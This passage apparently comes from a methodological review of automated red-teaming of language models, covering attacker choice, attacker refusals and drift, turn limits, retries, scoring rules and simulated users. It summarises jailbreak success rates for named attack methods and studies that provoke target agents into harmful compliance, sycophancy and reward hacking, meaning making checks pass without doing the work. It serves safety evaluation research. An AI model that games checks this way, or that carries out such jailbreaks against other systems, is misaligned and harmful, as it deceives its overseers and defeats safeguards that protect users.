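Capable models usually do well on every benchmark, so it is hard to tell which ability makes a good attacker. In Panfilov and colleagues' data, attack success correlated most strongly with the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro and less with the scientific and technical parts. They speculate that persuasion and psychological insight help, but MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam and doesn't measure persuasion directly. Weak attackers did worse partly because they sometimes failed to write their message in the required format, and the researchers counted these empty attempts as failures to attack. The smallest models were also prone to incoherent or repetitive output after fine-tuning.

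A second set of 50 requests supports the general trend. Every attacker succeeded more often on ClearHarm, a data set of unambiguously harmful requests, than on HarmBench, but the relation to capability was similar. With only one attack method, the correlation for the same pairs was 0.62 on ClearHarm and 0.67 on HarmBench. Both figures are well below the headline correlation of 0.88, so capability is probably a weaker guide for testers who use a single method.

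After special training, a model's exam scores may no longer predict how well it attacks. In *TROJail* (2025), a trained attacker's average success rate on unfamiliar targets ranged from 55.9% to 84.6%, depending on which target it had trained against. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play to attack other models, and notes that examples or high-level guidance can steer it strongly. Panfilov and colleagues concede that their framework may not capture the improvement when training turns a weak model into a much stronger attacker, because its MMLU-Pro score could stay the same. Exam scores are therefore a reasonable first guide to the skill of untrained attackers, but a poor basis for comparing them with specially trained ones.

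Some later experiments deliberately vary the attacker's size. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) tests its methods with a smaller and a larger Mistral model as the attacker, keeps the judge fixed, and labels each method with the attacker it used. Readers can then tell whether an improvement comes from the method or from the attacker model.

### Finding failures and ranking targets

Gautam and colleagues varied the attacker in their tool SimpleAudit and found a reason not to choose the strongest one available, even if stronger attackers find more failures. The attackers were four Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9, 35 and 122 billion parameters, and GPT-5. The targets were the three smaller Qwen models, each in a safety-trained version and a version with its ability to refuse removed.

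Stronger attackers lowered the safety scores of the safety-trained targets. With GPT-5 as the attacker, these scores were all low and nearly the same, so they were little help in choosing between the targets. Gautam and colleagues conclude that the attacker should match the capability range of the targets.

The choice of attacker also affected how well the scores separated the safety-trained models from their altered versions, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen run of the safety-trained model scores higher than a randomly chosen run of its altered version. With the 35B model as judge, replacing the 35B attacker with the 122B one reduced the AUROC for the smallest targets from 0.970 to 0.890. The altered models already scored close to the bottom of the scale, so the stronger attacker mainly lowered the scores of the safety-trained models.

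This second result is weaker than the first. Each AUROC is based on ten runs per version, and the 95% interval for 0.890 extends from 0.71 to 1. With the 122B model as judge, the stronger attacker raised the AUROC for the smallest targets from 0.955 to 1.000. SimpleAudit's experiment also provides little direct evidence on attackers that are too weak. Gautam and colleagues assumed that an attacker weaker than the target cannot probe reliably, so they required every attacker to be at least as large as the target. The 4B attacker therefore never faced a 9B or 35B target. Their claim that a weak attacker applies too little pressure is still plausible, and the curves fitted by Panfilov and colleagues support it.

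The flattening of those curves explains why differences between targets disappear at both ends. Suppose that two targets have failure rates close to $p$ and differ by a small amount $d$ on the logit scale. With $n$ independent runs per target, the difference in their rates and its standard error are approximately

$$\Delta \approx p(1-p)\,d, \qquad \mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}} \approx d\sqrt{\frac{n\,p(1-p)}{2}}.$$

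The ratio is highest when $p$ is 50%. For example, two targets that fail 45% and 55% of the time against a moderate attacker have a logit difference of 0.4. If a stronger attacker raises both rates to around 95% without changing the logit difference, the rates become about 94% and 96%. With 500 runs per target, the first difference is 3.2 standard errors and the second is 1.4. Testers would need about five times as many runs with the stronger attacker to distinguish the targets equally well. An attacker so weak that both rates are around 5% causes the same problem.

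But a stronger attacker doesn't always shrink the difference. In the table of fitted rates, the gap between Vicuna 7B and Qwen 2.5 72B falls from 25 points with the weakest attacker to 1 point with the strongest, while the gap between the two Llama models grows from 9 points to 35. An attacker that works well for comparing the Llama models may therefore be useless for comparing the other two. Testers can check whether an attacker suits their targets by running a small pilot and seeing whether the failure rates are well away from 0% and 100%. If they instead choose the attacker that shows the largest difference, and report the same runs they used to choose it, they will exaggerate that difference.

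The narrow band can also be a correct result. If every target fails against a strong attacker, none is safe to deploy where strong attackers are expected, and testing with a more moderate attacker would make some targets look like acceptable choices when none is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate defined by a stated threat model, which describes the attacks that matter for the claim. A company worried about casual misuse and one worried about skilled attackers might reasonably test with different attacker models and get different rankings.

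The attacker with the highest success rate may not be sufficient, even for finding failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the most successful attacker in Erdem's experiment, never reused login details it had found. Erdem notes that it could therefore miss attacks that combine information from several services.

### Attackers that refuse to attack

When an attacker model refuses to write a harmful message, that turn doesn't test the target. Unless the testers record such refusals separately, the turn looks like a successful defence. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate attacks in preliminary experiments. Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to act as the attacker.

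The main experiment had 15 conversations, one for each combination of five harmful goals and three targets. Each conversation had up to ten rounds and ended early if the target failed. A target failed if at least two of three judges scored its answer as detailed or full compliance.

| Target | Conversations with a failure | Rounds | Rounds lost to attacker refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 5 | 32 | 0 |
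| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 41 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 5 | 42 | 0 |

The attacker lost three of 41 turns (7%) against Gemini, two in one conversation and one in another. Owiredu-Ashley writes that it lost three of ten possible turns, but his other figures contradict this. Gemini's five conversations averaged 8.2 rounds, or 41 in total. He also reports about 336 calls to the three judges, or about 112 judged rounds, which matches the total of 115 rounds minus the three refusals.

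If the testers count the turns lost to attacker refusals as resistance, Gemini failed in 1 of 41 turns, or 2.4%. If they exclude them, it failed in 1 of 38, or 2.6%. The rate per conversation is 20% either way, because no conversation was all refusals. Attacks in the three lost turns could have raised that rate to 40%, or at most 60%, because only two conversations lost any turns. Even without refusals, the comparison with Claude's 40% would be unreliable because there was only one conversation per goal and target.

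The effect would be much larger if three in ten turns really had been lost. Suppose that each attack has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. Ten attacks then succeed at least once in 40% of conversations, and seven attacks in 30%. If the attacker refused 85% of the time, as GPT-4 did in the preliminary experiments, the rate over ten turns would be only 7%. In general, with $m$ turns, a refusal rate of $\rho$ and a success rate of $s$ per attack, the measured rate per conversation is

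$$1 - \big(1 - (1-\rho)s\big)^m.$$

Excluding refusals can overcorrect if the attacker refuses some items more often than others. For example, a test might have 50 mild items and 50 severe ones. The attacker never refuses the mild items, and 60% of those runs succeed. It refuses 60% of runs on the severe items, and 20% of the remaining runs succeed. Excluding refusals gives a failure rate of about 49%, but the rate would have been 40% if the attacker had attacked every time and succeeded at the same rate on each type of item.

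| Treatment of refused runs | Expected failures / runs counted | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 34 / 100 | 34% |
| Exclude | 34 / 70 | 49% |
| Rerun until the attacker writes an attack | 40 / 100 | 40% |

Exclusion gives too high a failure rate here because it removes mostly severe items, on which the target rarely fails. Dropping every conversation that contains an attacker refusal causes a similar bias, because conversations tend to be longer when the target resists, and longer conversations give the attacker more chances to refuse. For Gemini, dropping the two affected conversations would leave one failure in three, or 33%.

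Rerunning conversations in which the attacker refused keeps the intended mix of items, but it takes more runs and can fail if the attacker always refuses a particular item. If testers then use a second attacker for that item, the result no longer describes a single attacker. Repeated requests may also select milder attacks, which the attacker is more likely to agree to write. A careful report would give the number of refusals for each target and item, along with the failure rate under at least two ways of handling refusals.

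How testers should treat an attacker's refusals also depends on what they want to claim. If they want to know how much harm someone could do with a particular off-the-shelf attacker, counting its refusals as failed attacks is correct, because refusals are part of its performance. Panfilov and colleagues applied the same reasoning to badly formatted attempts. If the testers instead want to know how the target responds when attacked, they need to rerun the refused attempts or adjust for them in some other way. Counting a provider's errors as refusals is not justified in either case, and Erdem recommends logging the two separately.

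The attacker's refusals may also depend on the target. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's own refusals might have triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. This would be a target-by-attacker interaction, in which an attacker does relatively worse against some targets than others. The evidence is slight, however, because three refusals falling at random among the 115 rounds would all involve the same target about 12% of the time.

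### Drift away from the goal

An attacker can also keep writing messages but stop pursuing its goal. Owiredu-Ashley saw this in preliminary runs of up to 30 turns. After about 15 turns, the attacker began to copy the target's polite, helpful tone, and by turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights. He attributes this drift to the attacker having been trained only on single-turn attacks. As the conversation grew, the target's cooperative prose made up more and more of the attacker's input.

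Drift is harder to notice than refusal because every turn still contains a message and a reply. A 30-turn conversation may include only 15 real attacks, and the target's harmless answers to the other 15 messages will look like resistance. For the main experiment, Owiredu-Ashley cut the limit to ten turns and told the attacker not to copy the target's tone. He does not report how often drift occurred before or after these changes. Other testers could measure it by having a second judge read only the attacker's messages and mark those that no longer pursue the goal.

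One of the study's main observations is that average compliance scores fell or stayed flat after the second round. Owiredu-Ashley considers this consistent with targets that recognise the attack and refuse more firmly. Drift towards milder attacks in later rounds would produce the same pattern. So would the stopping rule, which removed every conversation in which an attack had succeeded by the second round and left only those in which the target had resisted.

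Removing an attacker's refusals can make it fail at its task in other ways. After their first fine-tuning, some of Panfilov and colleagues' attackers answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get an answer from the target. Further training on ordinary instructions reduced the problem. An attacker that never refuses may therefore still waste turns, so its refusal rate alone does not show that it is working as intended.

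### Instructions and context

The same attacker can give different results if testers change what it reads before it starts. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic for exploring a model's behaviour. Petri gives the attacker, called the auditor, a description of the behaviour to look for. The attacker invents a scenario and simulates everything around the target, including the user, the software tools and their outputs. A judge then scores the transcript on a set of dimensions, normally from 1 to 10. Petri is mainly meant to find worrying behaviour for people to review. According to Gautam and colleagues, its developers consider the relative scores more informative than the absolute ones.

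Slater and colleagues used two attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The targets acted as coding agents, and each attacker had 60 turns to plan and carry out its test. The researchers tested for three behaviours: harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking, in which an agent makes a project's checks pass without doing the work. For each behaviour, an attacker received no extra material, a real codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target on a related benchmark and that benchmark's abstract. They ran each combination 20 times and used the average score from a panel of three judges.

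The extra material made a large difference to reward hacking. The table gives mean scores with 95% intervals, and higher scores mean more of the behaviour.

| Attacker and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 (1.2–2.2) | 1.4 (1.1–2.0) | 4.8 (3.9–5.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 (1.1–2.6) | 1.6 (1.2–2.2) | 6.1 (5.0–7.1) |
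| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 (2.8–4.9) | 1.8 (1.4–2.3) | 7.0 (6.0–7.9) |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 (3.7–5.9) | 1.3 (1.1–1.7) | 9.1 (8.7–9.4) |

Slater and colleagues summarise the effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of exceeding any given score with and without the material. The codebase multiplied these odds by 0.28 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.52), and the transcripts multiplied them by 24.7 (12.4 to 49.2). The codebase's effect came entirely from the pairs with Grok as the attacker. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were already so close to the minimum of 1 that the codebase could hardly lower them.

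The results in the first column also suggest that a more capable attacker isn't always more successful. The researchers chose GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of frontier capability and Grok 4.5 as a model with fewer guardrails, but Grok drew more reward hacking from both targets. This may be because Grok was more willing to act as an attacker. If so, the result doesn't contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who had removed their attackers' refusals.

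The attackers probably gained more from a better description of their task than from the transcripts' evidence about each target's weaknesses. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the benchmark's abstract, which explains what the behaviour looks like and how researchers have provoked it, they still saw most of the increase. In a further test with different instructions for the same behaviour, the transcripts had no clear effect on the panel's scores, while another collection of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

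A lower score with a codebase does not necessarily mean a worse test. The codebase may have restricted the attacker's choice of scenario, in which case the score with it is too low. It may also have made the scenario more convincing. A target may take fewer shortcuts when the work seems real, in which case the score without the codebase is too high. The judges' realism ratings rose by 1.5 and 1.2 points in the two pairs where the codebase reduced reward hacking, which fits the second explanation but does not establish it.

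For the other two behaviours, the extra material had no consistent effect across pairs, but it could still change which target scored higher. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker, the mean sycophancy scores were 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.4 for Grok without extra material, and 4.1 and 5.0 with the codebase. The difference between the targets shifted by about 3.3 points (95% interval roughly 1.3 to 5.2). This is one of the largest shifts among many possible comparisons, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Still, the effect of the material on sycophancy differed between pairs in a formal test ($p = 0.001$).

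The extra material also affected refusals. In the harmful-compliance tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's provider flagged requests as a possible cybersecurity risk and refused them when GPT-5.6 Sol had the transcripts or no extra material, but not when it had the codebase. Slater and colleagues excluded GPT-5.6 Sol as an attacker from their analysis of harmful compliance, which left only the two pairs with Grok as the attacker.

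The confidence intervals in this study cover only repeated runs from a single set of instructions for each behaviour, not other wordings of the instructions, other codebases or other ways of describing the behaviour. In the main experiment, the interval for the transcripts' effect on reward hacking was far from 1, but the effect did not clearly reappear under the second set of instructions. The uncertainty from the wording can therefore be much larger than the interval suggests. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting such tests with several attackers, and their results are a reason to pilot several sets of instructions too.

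## Turn limits, retries and stopping rules

After choosing an attacker and its instructions, testers must decide how long it may keep trying. Tests with three-turn and ten-turn limits measure different quantities, even if everything else is the same.

### The failure rate by turn

Let $N$ be the turn on which the target first fails, with $N = \infty$ if it never would. The failure rate at a limit of $T$ turns is

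$$F(T) = P(N \le T).$$

Let $h_t$ be the chance of a failure on turn $t$ in runs that have had no failure before it (statisticians call this the hazard). A run gets through $T$ turns without a failure only if it gets through each one, so

$$F(T) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

If the chance is the same $h$ on every turn and every item, this becomes $1-(1-h)^T$.

Two hypothetical attackers show how much the turn limit can matter. Attacker A succeeds on 30% of items on the first turn and never on later turns. Attacker B has an 8% chance of succeeding on each turn.

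| Turn limit | Attacker A | Attacker B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8% | 22 |
| 3 | 30% | 22% | 8 |
| 4 | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| 5 | 30% | 34% | 4 |
| 10 | 30% | 57% | 27 |

Raising the limit from one turn to ten increases the average of the two attackers' rates from 19% to 43% and reverses which attacker has the higher rate. The standard deviation of the rates, which with only two attackers is half the gap between them, is 11 points at one turn, under 1 point at four and 13 points at ten. Testers who ran a four-turn pilot would conclude that the choice of attacker hardly matters, but in a ten-turn test it changes the rate by about 26 points.

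Owiredu-Ashley's results look more like those of attacker A. Three of the four failures came in the first round and the other in the second, so the failure rate over 15 conversations was 20% at a limit of one round and 27% at any limit from two to ten. The 88 rounds after the second produced no failures, but this is weak evidence that later rounds were harmless. It is still compatible with a failure chance of about 3% per round if the rounds are independent. At that rate, almost a quarter of the conversations still running would fail over eight more rounds.

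### Unequal items and attackers that learn

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the constant-chance formula to show how repeated attempts raise the chance of success. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. They caution that the formula assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, and may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of different difficulty.

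Differences in difficulty between items make the failure rate rise more slowly than the formula predicts. If half the items have a 16% chance of failure per turn and the other half never fail, the average chance is 8%, as for attacker B, but the failure rate at ten turns is 41% instead of 57%. The hazard also falls, from 8% on the first turn to less than 3% on the tenth, because the vulnerable items drop out as they fail. A falling hazard therefore doesn't by itself show that a target becomes more guarded as a conversation goes on.

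A single point on the curve can't show how the chance of failure varies across requests. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, without any attack. With one response per request, their strictest judge found no failures. With 100, it found at least one failure on half the requests. Every request might have a 0.7% chance of failure per response, or half might have a 5% chance and the rest none. Both explanations fit the two results reasonably well, but with 1,000 responses per request, the first predicts at least one failure on 99.9% of requests and the second predicts 50%.

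An attacker that learns from the target's replies has the opposite effect, because its later attempts are better than its first. *Adaptive Adversaries* gives the failure rate at five cutoffs, calculated from 945 saved battles by counting only the successes up to each cutoff. The last column uses the paper's counts to estimate the chance of success per round since the previous cutoff, among battles with no success so far.

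| Round limit | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All targets | Chance per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.95% | 0.32% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.81% | 2.22% | 5.08% | 3.70% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 4.13% | 3.81% | 7.30% | 5.08% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 7.30% | 6.67% | 13.02% | 8.99% | 0.8% |
| 15 | 7.94% | 9.52% | 16.83% | 11.43% | 0.5% |

(Another version of the results puts the range in the bottom row at 8.3–19.0%.)

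In these figures, the attacker's chance of success changes from round to round. If it had stayed at the first-round rate, attacks would have succeeded 4.7% of the time within 15 rounds, less than half the rate the researchers observed. The chance rises about fivefold after the first round, when the attacker has seen a reply, and then drops. Differences in difficulty between scenarios probably explain part of the drop, since six of the 21 never produced a success.

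The curve was still rising at the cap, with 23 of the 108 successes coming after round 10. The researchers say they set the limit at 15 rounds because of computing constraints, so the 11.43% success rate is not an estimate of how often these attackers would eventually succeed. The order of the targets also changed with the limit, with Opus failing more often than GPT-5.4 at three rounds and less often at 15, although neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

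Testers can estimate the success rate at each turn limit up to the one they used from a single set of runs, by counting the successes that occurred by each cutoff. This assumes that the attacker would have behaved the same way under a shorter limit. An attacker that plans around the number of turns available would behave differently, so testers would have to run it again at each limit.

### Rounds with a fresh target and turns in a conversation

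In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the target starts a new session each round, so a round is not a conversational turn. The 15-round limit is closer to a limit on how many chats an attacker may open than on how long one chat may run.

The researchers ran Opus as the attacker against three targets in three scenarios. They varied whether the target remembered earlier rounds and whether the attacker's instructions were written for fresh sessions or one continuing conversation. Each combination of these two settings had 54 battles.

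| Attacker's instructions written for | Target starts afresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sessions | 31/54 (57%) | 17/54 (31%) |
| A continuing conversation | 2/54 (4%) | 8/54 (15%) |

With the first set of instructions, giving the target a memory cut the failure rate by 26 points ($p = 0.01$). A target that can see several failed attempts has more evidence that the next one is an attack. But most of the reduction came from one scenario, in which the target extracts action items from a meeting transcript. Failures there fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18, while total failures in the other two scenarios fell only from 18 to 16.

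With the second set of instructions, the target failed more often when it remembered the conversation, though this difference could be chance ($p = 0.09$). An attacker told to build on earlier messages has little to build on if the target has forgotten them. The attacker's instructions were also wrong about the target's memory in two of the four conditions. In the two conditions with correct instructions, the failure rate was 57% with fresh sessions and 15% in a continuing conversation, but these conditions differ in instructions as well as memory. A failure rate for 15 rounds with fresh sessions can't be used as the failure rate for 15 turns of a continuing conversation.

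### Retries and restarts within the same turn limit

Two tests with the same turn limit can allow very different amounts of searching, because the exchanges an attacker discards when it retries or restarts usually don't count towards the limit.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of these allowances using five attack methods and four targets. Qwen 2.5 32B was the attacker throughout, and the limit was always five turns. In the generous setting, each method had roughly the retries and restarts of its original design, with up to 50 messages to the target. In the restricted setting, each method had one strategy, no restarts, at most three retries per turn and at most ten messages. The table gives the ASR in percent for two of the targets. The bottom row is calculated from the other figures.

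| Attack method | GPT-4o, generous | GPT-4o, restricted | GPT-5, generous | GPT-5, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 45.9 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 65.4 |
| XTeaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 56.6 | 31.8 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 35.2 | 15.1 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| Standard deviation between methods | 11.4 | 21.3 | 23.9 | 19.6 |

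On GPT-5, Chain of Attack lost 35.2 points and fell from first to second, while Crescendo gained 0.8 points and moved ahead of ActorBreaker. On GPT-4o, Crescendo rose from fourth to joint second, and XTeaming fell from second to fourth. The methods that lost most relied on restarts or repeated backtracking. In the generous setting, ActorBreaker could switch among five attack plans and XTeaming among ten. Crescendo had less to lose because it never restarts. Its gains are probably due to chance, since even the larger one, 5 points on GPT-4o, is only about one standard error.

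The restricted budget lowered the average ASR on every target. It nearly doubled the standard deviation across methods on GPT-4o and increased it on both Llama targets, but reduced it on GPT-5. Under Chain of Attack, GPT-5's ASR was 11 points lower than GPT-4o's with the generous budget and 35 points lower with the restricted one. Because Zhang and colleagues changed several allowances at once, their experiment can't separate the effects of restarts, retries and the message cap.

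Nguyen and colleagues had a similar result with two other methods against the model Vicuna 7B. DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, while a rewriting method succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both had up to five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting method on 16%. The second comparison also reduced the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the response limit. The rewriting method also makes extra model calls to revise its messages, so equal response limits don't mean equal computation.

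### Runs that end at the limit

A run that reaches the turn limit without a failure shows only that any failure would have come later. Such a run is called right-censored. In the *PsychoPass* data, 30.4% of the 7,525 conversations reached the eight-turn limit without a successful attack. Successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average.

The length of a conversation is therefore almost enough to predict its outcome. Ozmen and Majumdar trained simple classifiers to tell successful attacks from failed ones, and these reached an AUROC of 0.991, mostly because every failed attack had eight turns. When the researchers used only the first six turns of conversations that had lasted at least that long, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Testers can make a simpler version of the same mistake if they compare the average length or tone of failed and successful runs and attribute the difference to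 the target.

The six-turn subset also lets us estimate part of the curve. Of its 2,926 conversations, 21.9%, or about 641, later succeeded. The other roughly 4,600 successes must have come in the first five turns, so the failure rate would have been about 61% with a five-turn limit, compared with 69.6% at eight. The chance of success was still about 8% per turn over the last three turns. If that had continued, a 16-turn limit would have given a failure rate of about 84%, though differences between items would probably make the true figure lower. The turn counts leave out exchanges that the attacker retracted.

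The average number of turns in successful attacks is a poor measure of how hard a target is to break. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 3.08 turns over 998 successful attacks, with 289 successes on the first turn and some as late as turn 19. A target that nearly always fails could produce the same average as one that rarely does. The average also depends on the turn limit. Attacker B's successes take 1.9 turns on average with a limit of three, 4.8 with a limit of ten and 12.5 with no limit, although its chance of success per turn is constant.

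Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, can deal with censored runs. If $n_t$ runs reach turn $t$ without a failure and $d_t$ of them fail on that turn, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the failure rate is

$$\hat F(T) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\left(1 - \frac{d_t}{n_t}\right).$$

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is useful when some runs end early for reasons other than failure. If every run continues until it fails or reaches the turn limit, the estimate equals the share of runs that fail. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail on the first turn, server errors then end 20 more, and 7 of the remaining 70 fail on the second turn. Counting the 20 lost runs as passes gives a failure rate of 17%, and dropping them gives 21%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%$. It assumes the lost runs were as likely to fail as the runs that continued,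 which may hold for server errors but is doubtful for runs that ended because the attacker refused to go on.

Testers who doubt this assumption can report bounds. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, 13 battles ended early because the live scoring registered an event that did not meet the paper's main definition of success. The overall success rate is 11.43% if none of these battles would have succeeded later and 12.80% if all of them would have.

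*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the same approach to the number of attack strategies tried before the first success. It summarises the curve by the area under it up to the cap, so methods that succeed earlier score higher. This separates methods that reach the same final rate at different speeds, but the area also depends on the cap. For example, adding up the failure rates at each turn gives attacker A 0.90 and attacker B 0.45 at a limit of three turns, but 3.0 and 3.5 at a limit of ten.

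### Scoring any turn or the last turn

Testers also have to decide which replies count. Any-turn scoring counts a run as a failure if the judge finds a failure in any reply, while last-turn scoring uses only the final reply. The two rules agree if the run stops at the first failure and the verdict that stopped it is final. They can differ widely if the conversation continues after a failure. For example, a target with an independent 8% chance of failure on each of ten turns has a failure rate of 57% under any-turn scoring and 8% under last-turn scoring.

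*SEMA-AUTO* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses last-turn scoring for its main results and also reports a rate that counts a failure on any of the first ten turns. Last-turn scoring puts attackers that write all their messages in advance at a disadvantage. They can't stop after the target fails early, and Feng and colleagues note that the remaining messages may push it back towards refusal. An attacker that recognises its success and stops avoids this risk. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the trained attacker, which decides when to stop, succeeded 76.0% of the time in an average of three turns. The best attacker with a fixed plan always used seven turns and succeeded 54.8% of the time. Some of that gap may be due to the scoring rule.

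Any-turn scoring has a different weakness, because each reply gives the judge another chance to report a failure that didn't happen. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of safe ten-turn conversations. Stopping a run as soon as a judge reports a failure has a similar effect, because a false report ends the attack and counts as a success. Scoring the final reply again with a separate judge removes some of these false failures, but it can't restore the turns lost by stopping early.

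The appropriate scoring rule depends on the harm. Once a target has given dangerous instructions, a refusal on the next turn doesn't take them back, so any-turn scoring suits most tests of harmful information. Last-turn scoring makes more sense if only the final state has consequences, as when an agent discusses several plans and then carries out one. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports both rates, together with the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of conversations still safe after turn 8. It attributes part of the decline in safety over longer conversations to attacks that become stronger with each turn. A higher failure rate on the eighth turn than on the second may therefore reflect stronger attacks rather than the effect of a longer conversation on the target.

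### Longer runs and more runs

Testers with a fixed number of messages can use them for a few long runs or many short ones. The curve from single runs doesn't show which will find more failures. Attacker A finds failures on 30% of items on the first turn. This could mean that those items always fail and the rest never do, in which case repeating the runs adds nothing. It could also mean that every item has a 30% chance of failing in each fresh run. Then ten one-turn runs per item would find a failure on 97% of items, while one ten-turn run would find one on 30%. Testers can only distinguish these cases by running the same items again.

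Short runs are a poor substitute for long ones when the attacker depends on feedback. The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* won no battles without a memory of earlier attempts and replies. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, repeating the request was enough to produce failures in Llama 2.

How testers combine the extra runs matters as much as how many they make. If an attacker succeeds in 22% of runs on every item, averaging ten runs per item estimates that 22% with less error than a single run would. If the testers instead count an item as a failure when any of its ten runs succeeds, the same transcripts give a rate of about 92%. Feng and colleagues report both kinds of rate, for one attempt and for ten. Letting the attacker restart and counting each item only once raises the rate in the same way.

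Testers who keep every run separate can calculate the rate for any smaller number of attempts. If $c$ of $n$ independent runs on an item succeed, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs would succeed has the unbiased estimate

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of ten runs succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success is 20% with one attempt and 78% with five. Averaging this estimate over items allows a fair comparison between a test with five attempts per item and one with ten, as long as the testers did not stop at the first success. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success against budget as a curve. The points on such a curve come from the same runs, so an unlucky sample shifts many of them together, and the curve can look smooth even when the error is large.

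## Simulated users in safety tests without an attacker

Testers use simulated users to find out how a model treats ordinary customers, teenagers or people in distress, not what a determined opponent could get out of it. A simulator that provokes more failures than real users would is therefore as inaccurate as one that provokes fewer.

The error of such a test therefore includes the simulator's distance from real people as well as the scatter between simulators. If testers use simulator $s$, the rate they measure is

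$$\hat p_s = p_{\text{users}} + B + D_s + \varepsilon.$$

$p_{\text{users}}$ is the rate that real users would produce on the same items, and $B$ is the average error of all the simulators the testers might have chosen. $D_s$ is the difference between this simulator's error and that average, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance variation between runs. Testers can treat the simulator as a random facet, like an attacker. They can estimate $\varepsilon$ by rerunning the test and $D_s$ by swapping the simulator, but they need data from people to estimate $B$.

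Four recent experiments swapped the user simulator, but they measure whether an AI agent completes its task rather than whether it does harm, so their figures are only indirect evidence about safety tests.

### One target, four simulators and human participants

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the target fixed and changed only the simulated user. The target was GPT-4o, acting as a customer-service agent for an online shop in the τ-Bench benchmark. In each task, the simulated user has private instructions, such as to return a delivered order. The target has to find out what the user wants, follow the shop's policies and update the shop's database. A program then checks the final state of the database and whether the target's replies contain the required information.

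| Simulator | Success rate on 115 tasks | Standard deviation over 3 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The gap between the two Claude models is 8.9 points. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since a test that allows for picking the largest of six gaps gives $p \approx 0.02$. The standard deviation between simulators is a little under 4 points after subtracting the variation between reruns. The gap may exist because Sonnet 4.5 is better at playing a customer, or because it is newer than the benchmark and saw the tasks in training. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't easily separate the two explanations.

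They also recruited people to play the customer, with GPT-4o still as the target. Each participant did four tasks from a set of 18. The researchers had chosen these tasks by running the whole benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both target and simulator, and then taking three tasks from each of the six possible results, from no successes in five runs to five in five. The average simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%. (Comparing 45.2% with the 67–76% in the table would be a mistake, because those rates come from all 115 tasks.)

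The difference is only five points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The target succeeded with 30.8% of human participants on tasks where the simulated runs never succeeded, and with 39.0% on tasks where 60% of simulated runs succeeded. Ignoring direction, the gap averaged 15.1 points across the six levels of difficulty.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers selected them. A target that completes a task in 10% of simulated runs has a 59% chance of failing it five times in a row, so new simulated runs on the "0%" tasks would probably have had some successes. The selection method can't explain much of the 21-point gap at the 60% level, but one unusual task could, since each level has only three tasks.

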